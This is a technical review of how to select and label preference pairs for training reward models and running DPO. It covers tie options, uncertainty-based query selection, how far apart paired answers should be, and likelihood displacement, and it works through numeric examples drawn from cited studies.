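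Discriminability explains only part of DAPPER's advantage. DAPPER beat the standard method even when the program could decide every pair, because policies trained from scratch differ more than successive versions of one policy. The human test was also small, and the task was unusually clear because participants knew which two features mattered and could see the target.

Retraining took 12 to 13 minutes for every ten labels, which is reasonable for a simulated robot but not for a large language model. Chatbot developers could still train the discriminator on tie votes from a pilot study and use it to remove pairs that people probably can't judge.

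### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking evidence that annotators can give answers without having an opinion comes from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

PRISM contains 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Of 44 such cases in which the exchanges were identical, 25 were attributed to the lack of any real attitude and 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot.

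These classifications are hard to verify because they depend partly on whether the content seems to offer any basis for a preference. The ratings may also exaggerate the problem, since an annotator who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may only have changed how she uses the scale. A pairwise comparison would avoid that, but it's hard to see what comparing two polite greetings would measure either.

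Wu tested comparisons directly by having fifty people choose between pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet, though she had just rejected it.

This shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that the original choice was arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, so some people may have forgotten the other. Participants' 56.1% agreement with the original HH-RLHF labels is better evidence. By the formula above, it corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.7.

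Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a better noise model could handle part of this. For example, if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some answers contain no information about values and others follow the wording of the question.

Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins changed 40% of one reward model's preferences, while reversing them on the pairs with the largest margins changed 23%. This is surprising if near-ties carry little information. But the experiment made all of those labels wrong, whereas indifferent annotators would get about half of them right, so it is better evidence about bias than about indifference.

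Ghafouri and colleagues make an exception for pairs with a clear winner, so their argument is strongest for pairs without one, which are the pairs a uniform pool produces.

### Forced choice or ties

Forced choice gives developers a usable label for every comparison they pay for and stops annotators from marking a tie to save effort. Unsure annotators may also choose the better answer more than half the time.

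The DAPPER pilot gives a rough idea of how much noise forced choice adds. Suppose 100 people judge a close pair, 60 can't decide, and 32 of the other 40 choose the better answer, which therefore leads by 24 votes. If the 60 have to choose and guess at random, the expected lead is still 24, but its standard deviation rises from about 5 votes to about 9. The undecided people would have to be right about 65% of the time for forced choice to identify the better answer as reliably.

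Simulations also support letting annotators mark ties. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots with artificial teachers. On a difficult four-legged walking task, a teacher that marked close pairs as equal was more useful than one that always correctly picked the better clip. This is probably because a forced label pushes two nearly equal scores apart as if the difference mattered. These teachers knew the true reward, however, and real annotators will mark ties less reliably.

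Developers then have to decide what to do with the ties. They can drop them, train on them as fifty-fifty preferences, or use a model that predicts them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, try two such models. The simpler one, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α:

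P(A preferred) = σ(gap − α), P(B preferred) = σ(−gap − α), P(tie) = the rest

With a tie threshold of α = 1.1, two equal answers tie half the time. At a gap of 2, annotators choose the better answer 71% of the time, call a tie 25% of the time and choose the worse answer 4% of the time. The Fisher information on the size of the gap is about 0.21 per label, twice the 0.105 from a forced choice, because occasional ties indicate a moderate gap. This assumes that annotators share one threshold and that developers know it.

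Chen and colleagues tested the models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically for quality. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version as the winner, made the trained models worse. Adding them to the versions of DPO that model ties did not, and it kept the policy closer to the reference model. So modelling ties mostly prevented harm in these experiments. None of the ties came from people, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) acknowledges that its own data also lacks ties labelled by people.

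"Tie" can also mean different things. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million arena votes, counts both an ordinary tie and a vote of "both are bad" as half a win for each model. That is fine for ranking chatbots, but for developers checking a pool, "both are bad" means they need better candidates. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators a separate option for pairs that are both bad or impossible to judge. Two separate options would be better still, because a bad pool and an unclear question need different fixes.

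Giving AI annotators a "Can't decide" option may not be enough. Kadokawa and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to label their videos, noted that such models rarely choose this option, so they told GPT-5 to choose it whenever a statistical test found no significant difference. Even then, its labels were only 62% accurate on pairs from a single policy, compared with 85% on DAPPER's pairs.

The evidence favours giving human annotators a tie option in any pilot. In the main collection, developers could let annotators mark a tie and then ask which way they lean, which would keep any weak preference without recording it as a firm one.

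## Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Developers with a varied pool still have far more pairs than they can pay to label, because 16 answers to one prompt form 120 pairs. They can pick pairs at random or use active query selection, which chooses pairs by predicting how much each label will help. The classic selection rules all favour pairs the reward model is uncertain about, but they measure uncertainty differently.

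### Four ways to measure uncertainty

- Nearest to 50%: developers train one reward model on the labels they have, use it to predict the winner of every unlabelled pair, and label the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. Since entropy is highest at 50%, this is also called entropy sampling.
- Disagreement: developers train several reward models, often on different random samples of the labels. They label the pairs on which the predicted preferences vary most from model to model.
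- Information gain: with several reward models, this is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) explains that this favours pairs on which each model clearly predicts a winner but the models contradict one another.
- Optimal design: developers use the Fisher information of the existing labels to work out how uncertain each pair's estimated reward gap is. One version labels the pair with the widest confidence interval. Another, D-optimal design, labels the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the whole region of plausible reward weights.

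Suppose developers have two reward models and three pairs of answers about toothache. In the first pair, the answers differ only in that one opens with "Sure!", which slightly raises its score from one model and slightly lowers it from the other. In the second, only one answer asks what other medicines the user takes, and both models score it higher. In the third, one answer recommends a dangerous dose, and both models score it much lower.

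| | "Sure!" pair | Medicines pair | Overdose pair | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaps from the two models | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 8 | |
| Nearest to 50% (average prediction) | 50% | 84% | 99% | "Sure!" |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.0150 | 0.0123 | 0.0001 | "Sure!" |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.008 | Medicines |
| D-optimal design | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.010 | Medicines |
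| Widest interval | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | Overdose |

*For the two design rules, half the distance between the models' gaps stands in for the standard error of the estimated gap.*

The reason for the different choices is how much weight each rule gives to an even prediction. Let p be the predicted preference at the average gap, and let s be the spread of the estimated gaps around that average. The logistic function has a slope of p(1 − p), so a small spread s in the gaps becomes a spread of about s · p(1 − p) in the predictions. The scores are then roughly

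- disagreement ≈ s² · [p(1 − p)]²
- information gain ≈ s² · p(1 − p) / (2 ln 2)
- D-optimal design = s² · p(1 − p)
- widest interval = s²

Disagreement gives the most weight to predictions near 50%, because it squares p(1 − p). A pair with an average gap of 2 outranks an evenly matched pair under disagreement only if its estimated gaps are about 2.4 times as spread out, compared with 1.5 times under information gain or D-optimal design. The widest-interval rule ignores p, so it picks the overdose pair, where some models estimate a gap of 4 and others 8, even though a single label would almost certainly be the same either way.

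### Drifting toward pairs people can't tell apart

Choosing the pair whose prediction is nearest to 50% is flawed because two identical answers always get the top score. The reward model will always predict 50% for them, no matter how many labels developers have already collected.

Disagreement avoids exact copies, since every reward model gives both copies the same score and there is nothing to disagree about. But Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, argue that it still leads to pairs people can't tell apart. They analyse a set of reward models that each estimate the total reward of two stretches of robot behaviour. The estimates have normally distributed errors with the same spread c, and the error on one stretch is independent of the error on the other. Using an approximation to the logistic function, they show that

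disagreement ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = σ(gap / t) and t = √(1 + πc²/4)

Disagreement is highest when the true reward gap is 0 and falls as the gap grows. With c = 1, it is 0.063 at a gap of 0, 0.038 at a gap of 2 and 0.006 at a gap of 5.

The independence assumption is doubtful for near copies. A reward model that overrates one will probably overrate the other by about the same amount, and the errors then cancel in the gap. If the errors had a 0.99 correlation, disagreement at a gap of 0 would be only 0.001, lower than for an ordinary pair with a gap of 5. The proposition is more convincing for outputs that have similar rewards but look different to the reward model, such as the two explanations of how to poach an egg. In robotics, such outputs can include clips that look the same to people, because the reward model receives exact positions and motor commands while the annotator only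 watches a video.

To see how reward gaps affect human accuracy, Mu and colleagues labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, 60 pairs for each size of gap. Their choices matched the true reward less often as the gap narrowed. They knew the tasks well and had detailed instructions, so ordinary annotators would probably do worse. For a running robot, the instructions were to choose the clip in which it moved faster or, if the speeds were similar, travelled further.

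### Combining disagreement with distinct behaviour

S-EPOA, the method that Mu and colleagues propose, changes both the candidates and the selection rule:

1. Before collecting any labels, train a policy to perform many distinct behaviours, called skills, without a reward.
2. Train an estimator to predict how much reward each skill would earn under the current reward model.
3. Draw random pairs of clips, note which skill produced each clip, and score every pair as (1 + difference between the skills' estimated rewards) × (1 + disagreement), with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1.
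4. Label the pairs with the highest scores, update the reward model and repeat.

If the average reward gap is used as a proxy for the difference between skills, the medicines pair scores 2.4 and the other two score 2 each, so the combined rule leads to a sensible choice here. But it can also give a high score to a pair with an obvious winner, where every reward model agrees and developers would learn almost nothing from a label.

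Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on four walking and running tasks and three tasks with a robot arm. A program acted as the annotator. It labelled a pair of clips at random if the total rewards of the full runs they came from differed by less than a threshold, set at 10%, 20% or 30% of the average reward of recent runs. S-EPOA beat the earlier methods on most tasks.

The table shows how many of the selected pairs the program could tell apart at the 30% threshold.

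| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

When pairs were chosen by disagreement, between 64% and 76% of the labels were therefore random. S-EPOA's share was lower, but still more than half on every task. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show that choosing by disagreement made the problem worse. Most pairs in the pool may have been too close to tell apart.

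The simulated annotator also suits S-EPOA unusually well. It gets pairs wrong when two full runs have similar rewards, and S-EPOA estimates almost exactly the difference between those rewards when choosing pairs. Still, on the four-legged running task, S-EPOA also learned faster when the annotator made no mistakes, so avoiding random labels can't be its only advantage. Learning distinct skills first improved results on that task under both selection rules, so some of the benefit came from better candidates.

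S-EPOA had a higher average return than SURF, an earlier method that used disagreement, at every label budget, but the results varied so much between runs that the gains were uncertain. With 500 labels, S-EPOA averaged 444 ± 39 and SURF averaged 404 ± 116. With 10,000 labels, S-EPOA averaged 569 ± 197 and SURF averaged 468 ± 23.

### Accounting for the annotator's ability to answer

Information gain deals with hard questions more directly because it subtracts the annotator's own uncertainty, but the calculation has to reflect what annotators can perceive. The "Sure!" pair has an information gain of 0.044 bits only because the reward models predict that people care about the opening word. If a pilot showed that readers ignore it, developers could set both predictions to 50%, which would reduce both information gain and disagreement to 0. Selecting the pairs with predictions nearest to 50%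 would still include this one.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, the rule that gives its top score to identical movements. They recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

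In simulations with 100 different reward functions on four tasks, information gain also learned faster than volume removal. Giving the simulated users an "About Equal" option helped volume removal, but it still learned more slowly. However, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its questions may have seemed easy largely because the volume-removal questions were so hard.

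Developers can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues stop when every question would cost more than its information gain is worth. If a label costs as much as 0.05 bits are worth, developers should ask about the medicines pair (0.072 bits) but not the "Sure!" pair (0.044 bits). The rule is optimal because answers can overlap, so several questions together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. In practice, it's hard to say what a bit is worth, and the calculation depends on an accurate model of the annotator.

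### Early experiments gave mixed results

Choosing uncertain pairs may not beat random selection in practice. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and chose those on which three reward models disagreed most. They then repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. They called their method a crude approximation and said that developers should ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information.

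Hard-to-judge pairs can't explain this, because the program that supplied the labels always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Perhaps three reward models are too few to give a good measure of uncertainty. Choosing many pairs at once can also waste labels. If 100 pairs all differ only in whether one answer opens with "Sure!", they will all have similar uncertainty scores, although a few labels might be enough to show whether people prefer that opening.

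The following year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, reported that choosing clips by the same kind of disagreement estimate did no better than random selection and slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose clips at random. Getting better candidates by starting from human demonstrations helped much more, typically halving the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

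Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2021. On their four-legged walking task, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random selection over ten runs, even though they selected more pairs that the simulated teacher marked as ties. A third approach, which spread the chosen pairs as widely as possible over the pool, was slower and no better than random selection.

This is good evidence that a rule can select many near-ties and still be useful. However, the teacher in that comparison could mark pairs as ties, so near-ties could waste labels but could not add errors to the data.

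The benefit also depends on how much the reward model has already learned. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared selecting pairs by disagreement with selecting them at random on a simulated running robot. After 50 initial random labels, disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection 34.2. The advantage was smaller after 25 initial labels, probably because the reward models were still too poor to measure uncertainty. It was also smaller after 100, probably because random labels had already produced a good reward model. If this pattern is general, selecting by disagreement is most useful for a limited period, and studies that start with different numbers of labels could easily reach different conclusions.

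### A guarantee for ordering every pair

The theory has advanced further than these experiments. Zhao and Jun prove how many labels it takes to put every pair in the right order. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they were the same for easy and hard datasets. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and start-up costs, Zhao and Jun's algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to

ρ\* = the smallest achievable value of max over pairs [variance of the estimated gap / (true gap)²]

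where developers minimise over all ways of dividing the labels among the pairs, and the variance is the one they would get per label collected. A pair is expensive if its gap is small or if labels on other pairs reveal little about it. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound, which shows that no method that works for every possible reward can do much better when the gaps are moderate. The comparison is about 16 times looser when the largest gap is 5 than when it is 2.

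In the earlier example of unrelated pairs with one small gap, suppose 99 pairs have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. The widest-interval rule labels all the pairs about equally often until the order of the hardest pair is clear. This takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. A rule that stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

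Zhao and Jun use a simple greedy rule to get this saving. It labels the pair with the highest value of

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

The score is positive only when the interval includes 0, which means the order is still unclear. With half-widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the toothache pairs, the scores are 0.5 for the "Sure!" pair, −1 for the medicines pair and −4 for the overdose pair. The rule therefore chooses the near-duplicate "Sure!" pair, as it should if the goal is to order every pair.

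The general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm than the greedy rule. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, that developers can ask about the same pair repeatedly, and that no pair is exactly tied. The algorithm must also collect a second set of labels for every pair it selected in its main rounds, because the statistical bound holds only if earlier answers don't influence which pairs developers label.

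The guarantee is therefore of little use for a uniform pool, where many pairs are tied or nearly tied. Still, the greedy rule predicted human choices in HH-RLHF better than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with predictions nearest to 50% started slowly and eventually almost caught up.

### Random selection from a varied pool

A robotics experiment suggests that random selection can be hard to improve on. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a simulated running robot on preferences from two programs with conflicting goals, one favouring speed and the other saving energy. They compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Over five runs, the uncertain pairs gave consistently but only slightly higher returns, and selecting them took extra computation.

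Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each comparison matters more than which clips developers choose. With 300 labels from each program, clips of 50 time steps eventually led to better behaviour than clips of 35 steps or a single step, although the shorter clips led to faster learning at first. However, the change in clip length isn't really comparable in size to the change in how clips are chosen, since a single step shows almost no behaviour.

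The robot's pool was also varied from the start, because Adikari and colleagues trained an exploring policy to reach as many different states as possible before collecting labels, and drew the random pairs from its behaviour. Random pairs from such a pool are much more likely to differ in a useful way than those from a policy that nearly always does the same thing. The task may also have left little room for improvement, since 260 labels from each program were enough for adequate behaviour in another test, compared with the usual 3,900.

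A small difference in final return can still mean a large saving in labels if the learning curve is nearly flat. To measure that saving, researchers would have to compare how many labels each method needs to reach the same return.

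## How far apart the two answers should be

Developers can also choose pairs by how much the two answers differ. Some studies find that the answers should differ widely in quality, because the labels are then reliable. Others find that the answers should be almost the same apart from the trait being judged, because the label then shows what the annotator preferred. Both findings have good support, and they are largely compatible, because two answers can differ widely in quality and still be similar in other ways.

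### The case for wide gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels from HH-RLHF and used it to estimate the reward gap in every training pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the widest gaps, and trained a chat model against each of these reward models. GPT-4 compared the chat models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

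| Starting model | Before RLHF | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (widest 40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (widest 60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (widest 50%) |

*Win rates on 512 test prompts.*

The last two columns each report the best result from several subset sizes, which inflates both, but the wide-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. DPO gave a similar result, with a win rate of 73.6% using the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps and 66.8% using all pairs.

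Wide-gap pairs also had more reliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the widest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotation errors are more common when annotators had only a slight preference.

Lin and colleagues found the best trade-off at 50–60% of the data, and suggest that with fewer pairs the reward model learns too simple a preference. In the best subsets the average estimated gap was 1.9 to 2.1, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 in the full data. This is close to the most informative gap under Bradley–Terry, about 2 to 2.4. The match may be partly luck, since the scale of a reward model's scores can be wrong, but it suggests that the "wide" gaps in this experiment were moderate.

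The theory behind the experiment is less convincing. Annotators would choose the better answer with probability p, but a single label treats that choice as certain, so the training loss on a pair differs from its expected value. Lin and colleagues conclude that this error shrinks when gaps are large and consistent. To get there, they multiply one average that depends on p by another that depends on the gap, as if the two were unrelated, although p is a function of the gap. Without that step, the squared error for a pair is

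(1 − p)² · gap²

This measure is 0 for a tie, about 0.08 at a gap of 1.3 and about 0.001 at a gap of 5. Ties would be the best pairs by this measure.

It is also unclear why the chat models improved. On test pairs, the filtered reward models were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets, but they scored the two answers further apart. If the KL penalty stayed the same, these larger gaps would have let the policy move further from its starting point, which could account for some of the gain. This can't explain the DPO result, because the final training used no separate reward model.

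In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) select pairs by how different the texts are, so they don't need a reward model. They prefer pairs of answers whose embeddings have low cosine similarity. Because HH-RLHF has only one pair per prompt, they split the dataset into a more similar half and a less similar half, and compared both with a random half. They ran DPO on three models, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

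The less similar half of the pairs gave the highest win rate in all six comparisons, beating the random half by 1 to 5 points. Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts, and although the paper gives a 90% margin of error of 0.7 points, its standard errors imply about 7, so no single difference is strong evidence. The consistent direction is more persuasive, and GPT-4 also agreed with the original labels more often on dissimilar pairs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method saves 28% to 65% of labels, based on how soon the trained model separated the chosen and rejected answers in test pairs, not on the quality of the answers it wrote.

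Their other experiment suggests a limit to how far apart the two answers should be. On Reddit questions with three replies each, they grouped the replies into two clusters and paired the replies nearest the two centres. This gave a higher win rate than pairing the two least similar replies, a method that also had the highest loss rate.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

Neither answer has to be good, as long as one is clearly better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers from two smaller models, always preferring the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B to the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which uses much larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them, gave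 63.0.

In another test, the researchers took pairs from UltraFeedback whose answers all came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training Llama to imitate the preferred answers through supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it aligns with the correct direction. Suppose the stronger teacher has an alignment of 0.5 and the weaker one 0.3. Training pushes the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, so the net push has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the correct direction, even if the student's alignment is already 0.8. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions those errors rarely point the same way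 as the student's own, so the student usually improves if training stops in time.

The researchers tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o to score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse, both of which matched the largest model (72 billion parameters) with a smaller one (32 billion or 14 billion). In both cases, training lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones.

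*What Matters in Data for DPO?* disputes the emphasis on gaps. It argues that wide gaps help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen answers. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π ∝ (π_w / π_l)^(1/β) · π₀

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the rejected-answer distribution π_l and the reference distribution π₀ cancel, and DPO learns to reproduce the distribution of the chosen answers. In the paper's experiments, changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference, while better chosen answers helped even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same.

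Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers stopped helping much once they were about as good as the model's own. The formula is also consistent with this. When a weaker model writes the rejected answers, π_l no longer cancels, so DPO can amplify whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones and push the model beyond the chosen answers.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports that absolute quality matters much less than the score difference. Its test used 2,000 pairs of good answers and 2,000 pairs of bad ones, but the two answers in every pair had equal scores. A model has little to learn from such pairs whether the answers are good or bad, so the test is weak evidence against the importance of good chosen answers.

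### When the gap is too wide

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairing the best and worst answers from a large candidate pool to get the widest possible gap can backfire.

One study sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, it selected seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers give 21 possible pairings, and the study ran DPO with each pairing on each model, for 84 runs in total. The pairing that most often performed best combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it.

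They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate before training was 23.8%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below | 50.7% |
| Highest | 2 SD below | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 SD below | 48.3% |
| Highest | Mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| 2 SD above | Lowest | 39.4% |
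| 2 SD above | 1 SD above | 35.2% |
| Highest | 2 SD above | 28.4% |

Pairs of good answers with a narrow gap between them did worst, but the widest gap wasn't the best either. When Xiao and colleagues always paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, the win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

They blame outliers and a loss that stops responding when the gap is very wide. The table better supports the first explanation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 400 are each about three standard deviations from the mean. Two of the pairings then have the same gap of about five standard deviations. Pairing the highest answer with one two standard deviations below the mean gives a win rate of 49.1%, while pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with the lowest gives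 39.4%. The width of the gap can't explain this difference unless the lowest scores are much further from the mean than the highest. The worst of 400 answers is probably a very rare kind of mistake, so the model gains little from learning to avoid it.

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose using the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of the whole pool as the chosen one. Results improved as the pool grew from five to 200 answers, except for a slight drop in one model between 100 and 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, although on average it is only about 1.2 below. The difference doesn't seem to matter, since rejected answers anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked almost equally well.

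### The case for minimal contrasts

Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how much a model can learn from a small difference between answers. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After the researchers trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

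A difference of one heading between the two answers was enough for the model to learn from, because the answer with more headings was always preferred. But the pairs didn't show how many headings would be too many, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to general quality in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an answer, and GPT-4-turbo revised it to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. They treated the revision as the better answer. In one example, Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrected the number to three while keeping the outline. It also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even this pair differs in more than accuracy.

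Researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama on each with five methods, including DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

| Pairs | Shared words | Gain with DPO | Gain with best method | Best AlpacaEval gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.08 |
| Two Llama answers, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 | 7.63 |
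| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24% | −5.00 | 2.45 | 6.99 |
| Two answers from other models, judged by AI | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 | 2.94 |

*The middle columns show the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.*

The most useful comparison is between two datasets in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers, as revisions in one and as its own answers in the other. Only the revisions stayed close to the rejected answers. Training on the revisions raised Llama's score by 7.65 points. Training on GPT-4-turbo's own answers raised it by at most 2.45 points, and that gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the rejected answers. All the methods that learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers did worse on this dataset.

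This is good evidence that unrelated differences do harm. The evidence that revisions beat ordinary pairs is weaker, because the result depends on the training method and the test. With DPO, the revisions helped less than judged pairs of Llama's own answers. The revisions did best with a new method, APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On a later set of MixEval questions, their lead over the judged pairs shrank from 3 points to 0.6, and on AlpacaEval the judged pairs did better.

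The method also labels the revision in each pair as better without any human judgment, so developers who want to learn what people prefer would still have to show both versions to annotators.

Later papers disagree mainly about how large the quality gap between the two answers should be. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum reward margin and keeps the four pairs with the widest margins for each instruction. It lets each response appear at most twice to preserve some variety. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing answers with fairly similar rewards because very wide gaps are hard to estimate.

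*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also favours smaller gaps, arguing that easy pairs produce weak training updates. In DPO, the size of an update depends on a weight, σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model being trained favours the chosen answer. At the start m is 0 for every pair, so easy and hard pairs both get a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.05 when m reaches 3, so an easy pair produces weak updates only after the model has learned it.

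A fixed rule about wide or narrow gaps may therefore be the wrong approach. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) instead measures how far the model's current margin is from the margin it should have. The paper reports better results from selecting pairs this way than from using existing measures. One of those measures is the model's own margin, which *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses.

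### When DPO lowers the probability of both answers

Pairs of similar answers carry a further risk in DPO. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Some other answer must then become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the answer that becomes more likely can be the opposite of the one people chose.

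In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". A made-up example with three words shows how this training can go wrong.

1. Before training, the model answers "No" 85% of the time, "Yes" 10% and "Never" 5%.
2. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and scores it by multiplying that list with the model's current internal state. Suppose the first number measures how negative a word is and the second how mild. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1).
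3. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). The negativity they share has mostly cancelled, and what remains amounts to "less negative and milder".
4. Multiplying each word by this direction gives the change in its score. "No" loses 1, "Never" loses 3 and "Yes" gains 3.
5. The model now answers "Yes" 86% of the time, "No" 13% and "Never" 0.1%.

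DPO has lowered the loss by making "No" about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the model now answers "Yes". In the real experiment with OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes".

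For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a warning score from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Let a be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen answer and b the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = a · b − ‖a‖²

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. If a = (2, 1), a rejected answer with b = (2, 0) gives a score of 4 − 5 = −1, while one with b = (−1, 2) gives 0 − 5 = −5. The pair with the more similar answers is riskier. Long rejected answers tend to get higher scores because they add more terms to b, so the researchers correct for length when they filter data.

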